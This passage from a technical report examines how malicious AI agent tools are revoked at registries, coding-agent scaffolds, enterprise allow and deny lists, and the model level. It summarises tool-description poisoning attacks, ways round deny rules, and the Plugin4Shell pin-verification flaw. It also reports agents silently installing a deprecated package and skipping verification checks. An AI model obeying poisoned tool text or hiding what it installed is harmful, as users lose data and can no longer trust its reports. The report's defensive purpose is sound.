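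Blocking skills one at a time is a poor defence against someone who keeps uploading them. VirusTotal (2026) had analysed 314 skills from a single ClawHub account, all malicious, and the number was still growing. ClawHub's later rules, in *Moderation and Account Safety*, allow it to put a hold on a publisher as well as on a listing. It can then hide the publisher's existing skills and keep new ones hidden until somebody has reviewed them. For severe abuse, it can ban the account and cancel its access tokens.

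When ClawHub's own scanner flags a skill as malicious, it can automatically trigger a publisher hold. That stops a flood of uploads quickly, but a false alarm about one skill could hide everything an honest developer has published. ClawHub lifts holds when it confirms a mistake, so the harm to the developer depends mainly on how soon someone reviews the case.

ClawHub does not accept reports about vulnerabilities in other people's skills and tells finders to contact the publisher. The MCP Registry similarly leaves flawed servers listed. If the publisher of a skill or server with an exploitable flaw has disappeared, the finder may have no one to report it to at either registry.

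The blocks also come too late for some people who have already installed a skill. Unit 42 found malicious skills that set up a scheduled task on the user's computer, which kept the attacker's connection open even after the user removed the skill.

### Directories of agents

An agent can also depend on another agent. The accounting firm's agent might pass a tax question to a specialist agent at another company, using a protocol such as Agent2Agent (A2A). Each A2A agent has a card, a published file that lists its abilities and its web address.

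*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) notes that A2A has no standard registry. The firm's agent finds the other company's card at a fixed location on that company's site or in a catalogue the firm has chosen. No central body can therefore withdraw a dangerous agent for everyone. Cards can carry a signature, which shows that nobody has altered the card since its owner signed it, but the firm still has to decide whether to trust the owner.

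Proposals for an Agent Name Service would add a central body. In the first, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), a registration authority checks who is behind each agent, arranges its digital certificate and handles revocation. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, work this out in more detail. Outside monitors compare an agent's live internet records with a permanent public log of what its owner registered. If the two differ, the process runs as follows:

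1. The monitors publish signed reports with evidence. The authority must not act on a report from just one monitor.
2. The authority checks the evidence itself.
3. If the evidence holds up, the authority announces a suppression, and search services that follow its announcements drop the agent. It can reverse this step.
4. Revocation cancels the agent's certificates permanently.

Putting a reversible step first is a good idea, for the same reason that quarantine is better than immediate deletion. The draft also sets a target of under five minutes for a revocation to appear in the lists that clients check. But it gives monitors up to 24 hours to detect a changed record, so detection could easily take longer than all the other steps combined.

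The design is better at catching impostors than at catching dangerous services. Monitors look for changes in an agent's address, published description and ownership, so they might miss a server like Deadbugz, which changed only the text it sent to agents. If they report nothing, revocation normally depends on a request from the operator, and a thief has no reason to make one. The operator is also supposed to delete the agent's address records after a revocation.

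The second draft expired on 15 October 2026 and is not a standard, but parts of the idea are in use. GoDaddy's *Revocation* documents a working command that adds an agent's certificate to a public revocation list and flags its directory entry. The person making the request must choose from seven reasons, such as a stolen key or the end of a service, but the list does not include malicious behaviour.

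### Whether one decision reaches everyone

By revoking a tool at the registry, a few people can protect a very large number of users with one decision. Firms don't have to read advisories, keep inventories or even know that they have the tool. How well this works depends on whether users get their tools through the registry, whether other catalogues follow its decisions, and whether the registry has people to make them.

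The first condition holds only weakly for the official MCP Registry. The accounting firm can connect the Letterbox package without the registry by pasting a launch command into its scaffold's configuration file. In November 2026, the registry's working group was still aiming to list most of the popular public servers. The condition holds much better for npm and PyPI, because a pasted launch command usually downloads its package from one of them. It hardly holds for hosted tools, because once the firm has saved Letterbox's web address, its scaffold doesn't need to consult any registry again.

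Other catalogues can't be relied on to remove dangerous tools promptly either. The MCP Registry only recommends that they keep their listings up to date, and the LiteLLM malware stayed on Docker for almost an hour after PyPI had dealt with it. A shared feed of urgent removals that catalogues agreed to apply within minutes would help more than asking each catalogue to check hourly. A company can also run a private registry of approved tools and apply removals there itself, but this protects only scaffolds restricted to that registry.

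Staffing may be the hardest problem. PyPI had one full-time security employee at the end of 2024, and by 2026 it was receiving 700 to 800 new projects a day. It copes by giving trusted outsiders a role in the decision. By its own account, the MCP Registry does limited moderation. It relies on PyPI and npm, which have no code to examine when a tool exists only as a hosted service. ClawHub relies heavily on scanners, and skill scanners often disagree with one another. More automation seems unavoidable, and it is much easier to accept when the automatic step is a quarantine or hold that a person can reverse the next morning.

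## Revocation in the scaffold

The scaffold can block a tool even when a package registry can't. By the time npm withdraws the Letterbox package, the accounting firm may already have a copy, and the hosted version works without npm. In both cases, the model can only request `send_email`. The scaffold turns that request into a call, so it is the last place where the firm can refuse the call.

Refusing calls does not always stop a tool from acting. Once the scaffold has started the local Letterbox package, the program can copy files without waiting for a call. Plugin hooks run at set points whether or not the model makes a call. An agent that can run commands might also download the package again and run it directly, perhaps because an old skill includes that step. The scaffold therefore also has to stop the program and keep it from starting again.

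### Removal by the scaffold's maker

Visual Studio Code (VS Code) has a strong form of this control for its extensions, some of which supply tools to agents. Microsoft's *Extension runtime security* explains that when Microsoft verifies a report of a malicious extension, it removes the extension from its marketplace and adds it to a block list. VS Code then automatically uninstalls the extension, which protects even users who never read an advisory.

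Microsoft also blocks an extension if one of its dependencies has a vulnerability, whereas the MCP Registry and ClawHub leave that kind of problem to the publisher. Microsoft's approach protects users of extensions whose publishers have disappeared, but some users will lose a tool they rely on because of a flaw that might never have affected them. Switching the extension off would be less disruptive than uninstalling it, since users could turn it back on after a fix.

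The uninstall is automatic, but people have to investigate each report. Microsoft promises a first response within one business day, so a report sent on Friday evening could wait until Monday.

#### Delisting a Claude Code plugin

Claude Code's documented response to delisting is weaker. A Claude Code marketplace is a catalogue file, and its operator can delete a plugin's entry and record the deletion like this:

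```json
"renames": {
  "letterbox": null
}
```

According to Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*, Claude Code reads this record when it starts, drops the plugin from the user's settings, and shows a notice that the marketplace has removed it. If the operator leaves out the record, or the user has a version older than 2.1.193, Claude Code reports that it can't find the plugin.

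The documentation describes this as a change to the user's settings and doesn't guarantee that the plugin's files are deleted. The notice is also the same whether the plugin stole passwords or belonged to a retired product, so a user whose credentials had been stolen would learn that the plugin was gone, but not that the credentials needed replacing.

Claude Code also needs an up-to-date copy of the catalogue. Automatic updates refresh it shortly after a session starts, but they are off by default for most outside marketplaces. Someone who uses one of those marketplaces and never refreshes the catalogue by hand could keep using a delisted plugin for months. Even with automatic updates on, the plugin may not be removed until the second session starts, because the first session fetches the new catalogue only after Claude Code has read the old one.

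Users can act faster themselves by removing a whole marketplace. Anthropic notes that Claude Code then uninstalls every plugin they installed from it. This makes sense when an attacker controls the marketplace, but it is excessive for one bad plugin.

### Company allow and deny lists

Employers can make the decision for their staff. In August 2026, GitHub gave companies two lists for controlling which MCP servers its coding agent, Copilot, may run. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* describes an allow list of approved servers and a deny list of blocked ones. The accounting firm could block hosted Letterbox with a short entry in its settings:

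```json
{
  "deniedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://mcp.letterbox.example/*" }
  ]
}
```

The asterisk covers every address that begins this way. A rule can identify a server in three ways, each with its own weakness:

| Rule | What it matches | How a bad server could escape a deny rule |
|---|---|---|
| `serverUrl` | A remote server's web address | The attacker moves the server to a new address |
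| `serverCommand` | The exact command and arguments that start a local server | Someone starts the same program with a slightly different command |
| `serverName` | The label in the user's configuration | The user changes the label |

GitHub offers name matching only as a convenience and warns that it is not a security control.

Because Copilot matches commands exactly, a deny rule is easier to get around than an allow rule. If the firm denies the command that starts Letterbox 1.3.0, a user whose command names no version can still run the program. If the firm has approved only the command for version 1.4.1, Copilot blocks every other variant. An allow list also blocks servers the firm has never heard of. An allow list doesn't block an approved server that turns malicious at the same address, so the firm still has to notice the problem and change the list.

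The settings "fail closed", so Copilot blocks any server whose configuration it can't read or verify. A typing mistake might therefore cut off a useful tool, but it shouldn't let a dangerous one through. An empty allow list blocks every MCP server, which gives an administrator a crude emergency stop while the firm works out which tool is at fault.

An agent might still reach a blocked program through its command line. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* describes rules that make Copilot refuse shell commands matching a pattern, so the firm could also add a rule against any command containing `letterbox-mcp`.

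#### Plugins that are already installed

A block on new installations can leave existing ones running. Claude Code lets companies block a marketplace, and it checks the block when someone adds the marketplace or installs, updates or refreshes a plugin from it. Anthropic's list of these checks doesn't include loading a plugin that is already on the computer. If a company blocked a marketplace because it distributed a flawed plugin, people who had already installed it might keep the flawed version and lose access to the corrected one.

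VS Code offers more precise control through a company policy that switches off a plugin by name. The plugin stays visible, but the user can't turn it back on. This is a better first response because it stops the plugin without removing evidence that an investigator may need.

#### One list for each scaffold

A company's Copilot lists do not govern other scaffolds, even inside the same editor. VS Code can also run Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, but Microsoft says neither can enforce Copilot's rules. VS Code therefore disables both by default when a company has Copilot settings in force. Since version 1.147, administrators have been able to re-enable both, but the agents then run without Copilot's controls on MCP servers and plugins.

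Claude Code has its own allow and deny lists, and Anthropic lets a company supply a fixed set of MCP servers that users can't add to. The coding agent Cline also has company controls. A firm that uses three scaffolds may have to block Letterbox separately in each one, and a programmer who installs a fourth could restore access to it.

Some companies sell tools to reduce this work. JFrog's *Enforce MCP Usage in Claude Code with Managed Settings* describes a catalogue in which an administrator approves servers and then copies a ready-made allow list for Claude Code. Because the list is a copy, removing Letterbox from the catalogue in an emergency may achieve little until somebody also updates Claude Code's settings.

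### Private registries and gateways

A company can also run a private registry of approved servers and configure the scaffold to use only those. GitHub's support for this in Copilot is still in preview, and GitHub no longer recommends it as a way to restrict access. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* says that Copilot checks only a server's name or identifier, so a user can get around the restriction by editing a configuration file.

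VS Code also has to download the registry restriction. Since version 1.145, it has kept the last restriction it received if a later download fails. But if the first download fails and VS Code has no saved copy, the registry policy restricts nothing. Signing out clears the saved copy. Microsoft advises companies that need a dependable restriction to set one on the device.

A gateway is a program that relays calls between a company's scaffolds and remote servers, and it can refuse a call even if the scaffold would allow it. MCP's July 2026 revision makes gateways easier to build. According to Model Context Protocol, every web request must now carry the operation and the tool's name in a header, a short label sent ahead of the message, so the gateway can refuse a call to `send_email` without reading the email.

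The revision also removed sessions from the protocol, so each request is independent. A block at the gateway can take effect at the next call, even if the agent has been running all day. One rule covers every scaffold that sends its traffic through the gateway.

If the server is hostile, the gateway should block its address, because the server chooses its tools' names and could rename `send_email` within minutes. Blocking one tool by name is more useful when an honest publisher has a single faulty tool. Neither rule affects the local Letterbox package, because its calls never leave the bookkeeper's laptop.

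Companies might instead use a hook to check each call against a block list. Microsoft warns that if a hook in Copilot takes too long, Copilot goes ahead without it, even if company policy requires the hook. A slow connection to the block list could then let a blocked tool through.

VS Code's network rules address a danger that the other lists don't cover. Copilot's web-fetching tool can be limited to approved domains, and the limit holds even if the user has chosen to allow everything. This limit would have stopped the tool from opening the lookalike documentation page in AIR's `brand-landingpage` test. An agent might still have reached the page through the command line, where coverage depends on the platform and on whether the commands run in a sandbox.

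### What happens in a running session

Revocation often takes effect the next time a program starts, but an agent may be in the middle of a long task. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code gives different answers depending on what has changed:

| Change | When a running session picks it up |
|---|---|
| A plugin has a new version on disk | When the user reloads plugins, or in the next session |
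| The user's Claude account no longer includes the plugin | When the user reloads plugins, or in the next session |
| The company changes its central policy | Usually at the next hourly check, though some changes need the user's approval |
| The plugin is in a read-only container image | After someone rebuilds the image and starts the agent from it |

Suppose Letterbox is a plugin, and its publisher releases a fix at 10:00. If automatic updates are on, a session that starts at 10:05 will probably download the fix in the background, but it keeps using the version it has already loaded. The bookkeeper sees a message that Letterbox has an update, with the command to apply it. If the bookkeeper ignores the message and leaves the agent working until evening, the agent uses the flawed version all day.

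Reloading can also cost money. Claude Code caches its processing of the conversation, and changing plugins can invalidate that cache. When a change would do so, Claude Code warns the user and leaves the change pending until the user forces it, which costs one full-price request. Avoiding that cost is a good reason to delay a cosmetic update, but a poor reason to keep a malicious plugin running.

Central policy works better for running sessions. Anthropic states that Claude Code fetches a company's central settings at startup and checks for changes every hour. Most changes then reach a running session without a restart, so the delay can be up to an hour. Changes to hooks and certain other settings can take longer because they may wait for the user to accept them.

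A company can build plugins into a container image, a ready-made copy of a complete system, so that each agent starts quickly. Claude Code treats those plugins as read-only and turns off their automatic updates. It also blocks attempts to update or remove their marketplace and advises asking an administrator for a new image. A user can still disable a plugin, but many of these agents run unattended.

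Claude Code can replace some plugins during a session. If a plugin's files come from a command on the user's computer, Claude Code reruns the command once per session and usually reloads the plugin if the output has changed. The delays for other plugins are therefore a design choice. They make sense because a tool that changes halfway through a task could cause errors, but that reason is much weaker when a delay leaves malware connected.

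Even a successful removal doesn't erase what the model has already read. If Letterbox's description contained an instruction to collect passwords, that instruction may remain in the conversation after the tool is removed, as the names of deleted tools did in Li and Gao's tests. After removing a hostile tool, ending the session and starting a new one is safer than reloading.

### Expiry times on tool lists

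MCP's July revision also lets servers attach an expiry time to their tool lists. The `ttlMs` field sets how many milliseconds a scaffold can treat the list as fresh, and `cacheScope` sets whether different users can share the saved copy. Scaffolds no longer have to keep a connection open just to learn that a list has changed.

If Letterbox sets `ttlMs` to 3,600,000, its list stays fresh for an hour. A scaffold that fetched the list at 10:00 might still offer `send_email` at 10:50, even if Letterbox withdrew the tool at 10:10. This does little harm when the publisher is honest, because Letterbox can refuse the calls.

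A registry or the accounting firm cannot use the field to revoke a hostile server or warn the scaffold about it, because the server sets its own expiry time. The server could set it to a year, so that scaffolds had no reason to ask for a new list, or to one second, so that it could swap in hostile descriptions soon after a reviewer had looked at the harmless ones. If a scaffold has a block list, it should check the block list before every call, however fresh the tool list is.

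### Asking again when a tool changes

A scaffold can detect altered descriptions by itself, using the fingerprints that Fogel recommended after Deadbugz. The usual kind of fingerprint is a hash, a short value computed from the text that changes if even one letter does. The process would run as follows:

1. The user approves `send_email`, and the scaffold stores a hash of its name, description and input fields.
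2. Whenever the scaffold fetches the tool list again, it computes a new hash.
3. If the two hashes differ, the scaffold withholds the tool, shows the user what has changed and asks for approval again.

For plugins that come from a command, Claude Code already shows the user the exact command before the first run and records the user's approval. If the marketplace later changes the command, Claude Code displays the new one. Until the user accepts it, Claude Code keeps the installed version and stops rerunning the command. Scaffolds could apply the same procedure to MCP tool descriptions.

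Honest publishers edit descriptions too, so users may tire of the approval requests. A company could instead send the changes to one trained reviewer, whose approval would apply to every employee.

Digital signatures could make that approval portable. A signature attached to a definition lets a scaffold check who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since. If Letterbox signs its own definitions, the signature protects against outsiders but not against Letterbox, which can sign a malicious description. A signature from an independent reviewer is more useful, because a new description would fail the check until the reviewer had approved it.

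Hashing or signing tool definitions would not have caught `postmark-mcp`, because the theft was carried out by its code. These checks are worth having against hostile descriptions, but a scaffold also needs a way to pin the code itself.

### Pinning and updating

Local code can be pinned. A Claude Code marketplace can pin a plugin to a commit, a saved state of a repository identified by a 40-character hash. If the plugin comes as a zip file, the marketplace can record the file's hash, and Claude Code refuses a download that doesn't match.

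Red Hat (2026) warns that someone who reinstalls an unpinned plugin gets whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment. One malicious change there reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards.

Pinning also keeps out repairs. A firm that had pinned `mcp-remote` to version 0.1.15 would have kept a flaw that could give an attacker control of its computers. Installing every update to `postmark-mcp`, however, would have brought in the version that copied the firm's emails. When a new version appears, the scaffold can't distinguish a repair from a malicious change.

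Claude Code can also fail to install a fix. If a publisher declares version 1.0.0 and then corrects the code without changing that number, Claude Code keeps the old copy. The marketplace's operator may be unable to help by declaring a new number in the catalogue, because the number in the plugin's own file overrides it without warning. A publisher rushing to fix a flaw could easily forget to change the number and believe that customers were safe.

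A reasonable compromise is a cooldown like the one PyPI recommends, with security fixes exempt. For an ordinary package, an update program can recognise a security fix by finding an advisory that names the fixed version. Skills and hosted servers mostly lack such advisories, and the scaffold shouldn't rely on the publisher's own claim, since an attacker would call the malicious version an urgent security fix.

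Waiting to install an update also works better if the scaffold checks a block list just before installing it. Otherwise, the scaffold could wait three days and then install a version already known to be malicious, if the publisher's repository still offered it. The scaffold should also check pinned versions each time they start, because pinning prevents changes but doesn't show whether the version was safe in the first place.

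### Plugin4Shell: pins that nobody checked

In May 2026, AIR found that four coding agents didn't check that they had installed the pinned version. AIR told the vendors in June and published the flaw, which it named Plugin4Shell, on 17 September.

The scaffolds requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the scaffold would still report that the pinned commit was installed. This could happen even if the marketplace had reviewed the plugin properly and written the correct pin.

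The fix is a short check in the scaffold, which has to compare the downloaded plugin's commit with the pin and stop if they differ. Marketplaces can't do this, because the check has to run on the user's computer. They could block one form of the attack by accepting repositories only from hosts that forbid the trick it relies on. But AIR points out that this would exclude hosts the scaffolds officially support and would not protect Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent.

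The four vendors responded very differently:

| Scaffold | Latest known response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, dated 16 June |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No reported fix as of 27 September |
| Gemini CLI | Google will not fix it, because it is retiring the product for most users |

AIR says Anthropic confirmed its fix on 17 June, but the notes for that release list nine other changes and don't mention pins. A company that uses release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to install this one quickly. OpenAI's public change log does mention that Codex now verifies plugin commits.

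As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE identifier and none of the four vendors had published an advisory. Vendors sometimes keep a fix quiet so that attackers don't learn about the flaw before users have updated. That could justify Anthropic's silence in June, but it was a poor reason once AIR had published the details. Even then, a scanner that relied on CVE records couldn't have warned the accounting firm about its old copy of Claude Code. The flaw is an ordinary one in identifiable versions of a product, so it would fit the CVE rules much more easily than a hostile tool description would.

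AIR calls Plugin4Shell a "zero-click" attack because a scaffold that updates plugins automatically could replace a good plugin with a malicious one without any action by the user. In Claude Code, automatic updates are off for most outside marketplaces, according to Anthropic's documentation, so Trent (2026) is too broad in writing, in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, that Claude Code updates plugins by default. Users of those marketplaces were still exposed, but they would normally have had to install or update something first. AIR's estimate of millions of affected agents therefore probably includes many that an attacker could not have reached without user action.

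Companies can respond to such a flaw by forcing an update of the scaffold. Microsoft lets administrators set a minimum version of VS Code, and its AI features don't work in older versions. This is a strong control, but it only helps once a patched version exists. Until Copilot has one, a company's best protection is to limit which marketplaces its staff can use and to check who owns the repositories behind their plugins.

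### Users without an administrator

Most of these controls require somebody to manage the scaffold. A programmer working alone has no company deny list, gateway or minimum version, and has to find and remove a bad MCP server by hand. The main exception is VS Code's block list, which protects all the editor's users. However, Microsoft describes it as covering only extensions.

Scaffold makers could offer the same protection for MCP servers, skills and plugins by having each scaffold refuse to run any tool on a shared malware list. Downloading the whole list would be better for privacy than checking each tool with the maker, because those checks would reveal what every user had installed.

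The best argument against revocation in the scaffold is that it gives a few companies power over what people run on their own computers. A scaffold maker might block a competitor, for example. A public list of blocks, with a reason for each, would make abuse easier to spot. Users who manage their own computers could also have the right to override a block after a clear warning, though some would then run malware because they believed a hostile skill's claim that the warning was a mistake.

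## Revocation at the model

A programmer working alone may have no administrator or block list, but probably uses a model from one of a few companies. If those companies could stop their models from using Letterbox, a few decisions would protect people whose scaffolds have no block list. "Model-level revocation" could mean any of four methods, of which only training changes the model itself.

| Method | What changes | When it can take effect |
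|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned | With the next model release, perhaps months later |
| Warning in the context | The text that the model reads | At the next step after somebody adds the warning |
| Classifier | A separate program that screens the model's tool calls | At the next call after an update to that program |
| Block at the developer's service | The developer's own software, when it makes the tool call | At the next call after the developer adds the block |

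Training is too slow for an emergency. The developer would have to teach the model to avoid Letterbox, test the result, release it and get customers to switch. Anyone who stayed on the older version would keep the old behaviour, as would anyone running a downloaded open-weight model. Training is also hard to undo. If an attacker hijacked Letterbox and its owner recovered the account two days later, models might keep avoiding a safe tool until the next release. Training makes more sense for tools that have permanently shut down.

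A warning is much quicker than changing the model's weights. The accounting firm can add one to its agent's instructions, the scaffold's maker can add one for all its users, and Letterbox can put one in its own tool description. But the model still decides whether to use the tool, so the warning works only if the model heeds it.

A classifier, often a smaller model, inspects each call that the main model proposes and blocks those that look harmful. It might block a call that sends passwords to a stranger even if nobody has identified the tool as dangerous. Once somebody has identified the tool, a list of blocked tools is simpler and doesn't rely on guesswork. A classifier would probably have allowed every call to `postmark-mcp`, because the calls themselves looked harmless.

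The fourth method is for the model company to refuse to connect to the tool, which works only when that company makes the tool call. Usually the firm's scaffold makes it, but Anthropic and OpenAI also let customers include a remote MCP server's web address in a request to the model. The model company's own machines then connect to the server and call its tools. Refusing to connect to hosted Letterbox would cut it off for every customer who used it this way, whatever the model decided. This would work like a scaffold's deny list, but the model company would run it instead of the firm.

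The developer might also spot some dangers early, because it would see the tool definitions that one server sends to many customers. Deadbugz changed its descriptions after a client's third call, and a service that had kept the earlier ones could have detected the change. But this kind of block can't cover the local Letterbox package, or the hosted version when the firm's own scaffold makes the connection.

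### MCPhantom: abandoned servers in the training data

Models can also bring back a tool that its maintainers have abandoned. Anthropic published a set of reference servers in MCP's early days, and the maintainers archived some of them in May 2025. The archived repository has a notice that it will get no more security updates. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that agents were still choosing these servers, a pattern that security researchers at Glow Labs named MCPhantom.

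Glow Labs reviewed transcripts of real coding sessions. In one example, the agent needed an MCP server for GitHub and chose the abandoned reference server, even though GitHub maintains its own. The researchers found the same behaviour in Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and two other Claude products, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of them, the agent appeared to have taken the server's name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name, which suggests that users seldom cause the problem themselves. Because the sample excluded all other sessions, these percentages don't measure how often agents choose deprecated servers.

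The deprecated packages that Glow Labs counted were downloaded from npm more than 17.3 million times after July 2025, or roughly a million times a month. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, since an agent that starts in a fresh container may download the same package every time. But five of the packages were among npm's top hundred for MCP, so people were clearly still using them.

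Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in the reference servers. The worst was in a server that lets an agent control a web browser through Puppeteer. If the agent reads hostile text from an attacker, the attacker can make the server start any program on the computer instead of the browser. The user has approved web browsing, and the scaffold applies that approval to the other programs too. Zorz reports no known attacks.

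The maintainers closed Glow Labs' report as out of scope because the server was unmaintained. None of the four flaws has a CVE identifier, although the CVE rules allow them for abandoned products. Scanners therefore have no CVE record to match, and most inventories would miss the servers anyway. The maintainers said they would consider deprecating the npm package, but `npx`, which commonly downloads and starts such servers, installs deprecated packages too.

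Marking a package as deprecated may do little to stop an agent from installing it. In one session, an agent looked up a package on npm, as a careful person would, and received the notice "This package is deprecated". It installed the package anyway and never told the user. A single case can't establish how often this happens.

#### Who could fix it

Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, told Zorz that four groups could act. Scaffold makers could block deprecated servers or warn about them, including those already installed, but this would protect only the users of those scaffolds. Model developers could update the information in their models, though Cohen thinks this is unlikely because of the cost. The packages' owners could fix the flaws, and security companies could intervene before an installation runs.

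Cohen considers a repair by the owners the only fix that protects people who keep using these servers. An easier option is for the owners to publish one last version that won't start and names a replacement. Anyone whose launch command doesn't specify a version would probably get it before long. This would break some working set-ups without notice, which may be why maintainers are reluctant, but those set-ups contain a flaw that nobody plans to fix.

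Developers release new models fairly often for other reasons, and each release is a chance to train the model on the fact that a server has been archived. That hasn't solved the problem so far. The old servers' names appear in years of tutorials and configuration files, and a model's training data may include all of these but only a few mentions of the archive notice.

### Old versions, and what happens when software blocks them

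Glow Labs' transcripts can't be used to estimate a rate, but an experiment at the Swedish university KTH measured one for a related habit, asking for the latest release of a package. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave coding agents 60 tasks that needed an outside package, without mentioning any package in the instructions. They ran each task three times with Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and three times with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in another scaffold, OpenCode.

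When the agent used the expected package, the version was out of date in 29% of Opus's runs (42 of 146) and 39% of DeepSeek's (54 of 139). Most of the Opus cases came from GitHub Actions, where both models chose an outdated version every time. They wrote version 4 of a common action from memory when version 7 was out. Without those runs, the rates fall to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

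The agents did best where an ordinary command looked up the latest version for them. For npm and PyPI packages, neither model chose an old version in any run. For Java packages, Opus usually checked the public registry first and chose an outdated version in 6 of 30 runs, while DeepSeek checked less often and chose one in 19. In one run, DeepSeek found the newest release of a database connector but still chose a much older one "for predictability".

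YUL, a program built by Sharma and colleagues, runs as a hook in the scaffold. When the agent tries to write an old version into a project's dependency file, YUL blocks the write and returns a message naming the latest release, and the agent tries again. With YUL installed, Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 cases and DeepSeek in 52 of 54.

Sharma and colleagues argue that instructions alone can't guarantee this result, but they didn't test such instructions, so their results don't show how much the block adds to a good prompt. The results do show that models nearly always accept a correction when it comes with a refusal. This makes the agent's behavior in Glow Labs' transcript less discouraging, because npm's notice didn't block the package from being installed.

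A hook that requires the latest release can direct agents to malware, as it would have during the LiteLLM attack in March 2026, when the newest versions were malicious. A better hook would apply a cooldown to new releases and check a malware list as well as the registry.

### Whether models notice dangerous tools

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used 45 real MCP servers to test whether models resist hostile tool descriptions. Each test added a poisoned tool whose description told the model to misuse a legitimate one, so the attack did not require the agent to call the poisoned tool. For example, a description might claim that all email had to go to a different recipient for "secure routing".

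The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across 20 model settings, and 72.8% of the time with OpenAI's o1-mini. Changing one detail of a call that the user wanted, such as the recipient, worked better than provoking a separate call. More capable models were often easier to fool, apparently because they followed instructions better. Turning on reasoning mode in Qwen3-8b, a small model, raised the attacks' success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%.

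These models are long out of date, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, and how the attacks failed is more instructive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but even it recognised and rejected the hostile instruction in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually just carried on with the user's task, so the user would have had no warning that a connected tool was hostile.

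A newer test gives lower figures, though its design differs too much for a direct comparison. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) completed 2,579 runs with four models in email, document and cryptocurrency tasks. Poisoned tool descriptions succeeded in 22.6% of runs. Instructions hidden in images succeeded in 38.7%, and any check that read only the tool's text would miss them.

#### The same model in a different scaffold

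Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, asked coding agents to set up projects whose instructions contained a trap, such as a misspelled package name, a package version with known flaws or an untrusted package source. They tested nine pairings of scaffold and model, and counted a trap as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installing anything.

The agents reliably caught obvious misspellings, such as `tranformers` for `transformers`. They did worse with plausible names, such as `azurecore` for `azure-core`, and almost all of them missed untrusted sources. A strange web address in a setup file looks much like the legitimate ones that thousands of projects use.

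The scaffold mattered as much as the model. In one comparison using the same model, agents caught an untrusted source on the local machine in 10 of 10 runs with one scaffold and in 9 of 30 with others. When the source was an outside web address, the result reversed, with agents catching it in 0 of 10 runs with the first scaffold and in 10 of 10 in the comparison runs. A developer that tested its model in one scaffold would therefore learn little about how safely the model installs packages in another.

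Security instructions helped, but only against the danger they named. In a test on versions with known flaws, agents given a prompt about versions caught the problem in 10 of 10 runs, versus 2 of 10 in the comparison group. The same prompt didn't make agents more careful about sources. Specific instructions suit revocation quite well because a revocation notice names a particular tool. A general instruction to be careful with dependencies is unlikely to help much.

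The models often had the knowledge they needed. One agent installed `tdqm`, a misspelling of the popular package `tqdm`. When somebody later asked whether it had verified the package, it described in full the checks it had skipped. Bagmar and Saraf recommend combining a short security prompt with a fixed check of names, sources and versions before any installation, and report that this closed most of the gap.

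#### Warnings in the tool's own description

An honest publisher can use a tool's description to protect users while it repairs the tool. Shi and colleagues built SpellSmith, a system that adds warnings about dangerous inputs to the description and then has the model review its call before the scaffold sends it. They wrote 792 hostile prompts to exploit flaws in MCP servers, and one succeeded with SpellSmith in place.

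That result could be useful during the weeks that an MCP fix usually takes. Letterbox could tell models to reject subject lines containing command characters, which would help whenever the model wrote the subject line. Few publishers do anything like this yet. Only 7% of the 1,856 tools that Shi and colleagues examined had any security guidance in their descriptions.

SpellSmith assumes that the publisher is honest and the attacker controls only the input, so it offers no protection against a malicious publisher, who writes the tool's description. It also would not have helped with the `mcp-remote` flaw, which an attacker could exploit before the model chose a tool.

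### Agents that respond to their own incidents

An agent that fails to avoid a danger might still notice the damage and limit it. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), which is unrelated to the start-up of the same name, describes a framework for this. Developers write rules in plain language, each with a trigger that names the tool that activates the rule, a check that describes the incident, and a remedy for the agent to carry out.

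Suppose a coding agent copies a system's password file into an open folder. The process runs as follows:

1. The agent finishes the step, and the framework finds the rules that apply to the tool it used.
2. The agent inspects the folder and decides whether an incident has occurred.
3. It deletes the copy, checks that no other sensitive files remain there, and ends the original task.
4. It writes a new rule that blocks similar plans in future.

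The tests used GPT-5 and covered three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Time to detect | Time to contain and repair | Time to write the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6.9 s | 10.5 s | 49.3 s |
| Simulated household tasks | 8.6 s | 22.2 s | 94.0 s |
| Web browsing | 11.7 s | 25.9 s | 36.3 s |

In the coding tests, 28 of 30 tasks involving untrusted software led to an installation. The agent detected and cleaned up after all 28, and wrote rules that prevented a repeat. The rules also carried over to similar tasks. In a sample of 100 risky coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 in the first round to 6 in the second and none in the third.

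When Xiao and colleagues removed the written remedies and let the agent work out its own response, success fell from 98% to 77% for web browsing and from 92% to 81% for household tasks. This is a good reason to put specific instructions in advisories, because an agent told which file to delete and which setting to change will probably do better than one told only that Letterbox is dangerous.

The coding results are less reassuring for real malware than they look. The developers knew the categories of danger in advance and wrote rules for them. The check also comes after the tool has run. A malicious package can steal credentials during installation, and removing it ten seconds later wouldn't get them back. The agent also judges its own conduct, so if a hostile description has led it to treat copying the password file as a routine security step, it may make the same mistake when the framework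 prompts it to check for problems. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the check depends on the agent's reasoning and suggest passing uncertain cases to a person.

### Whether a capable model makes revocation unnecessary

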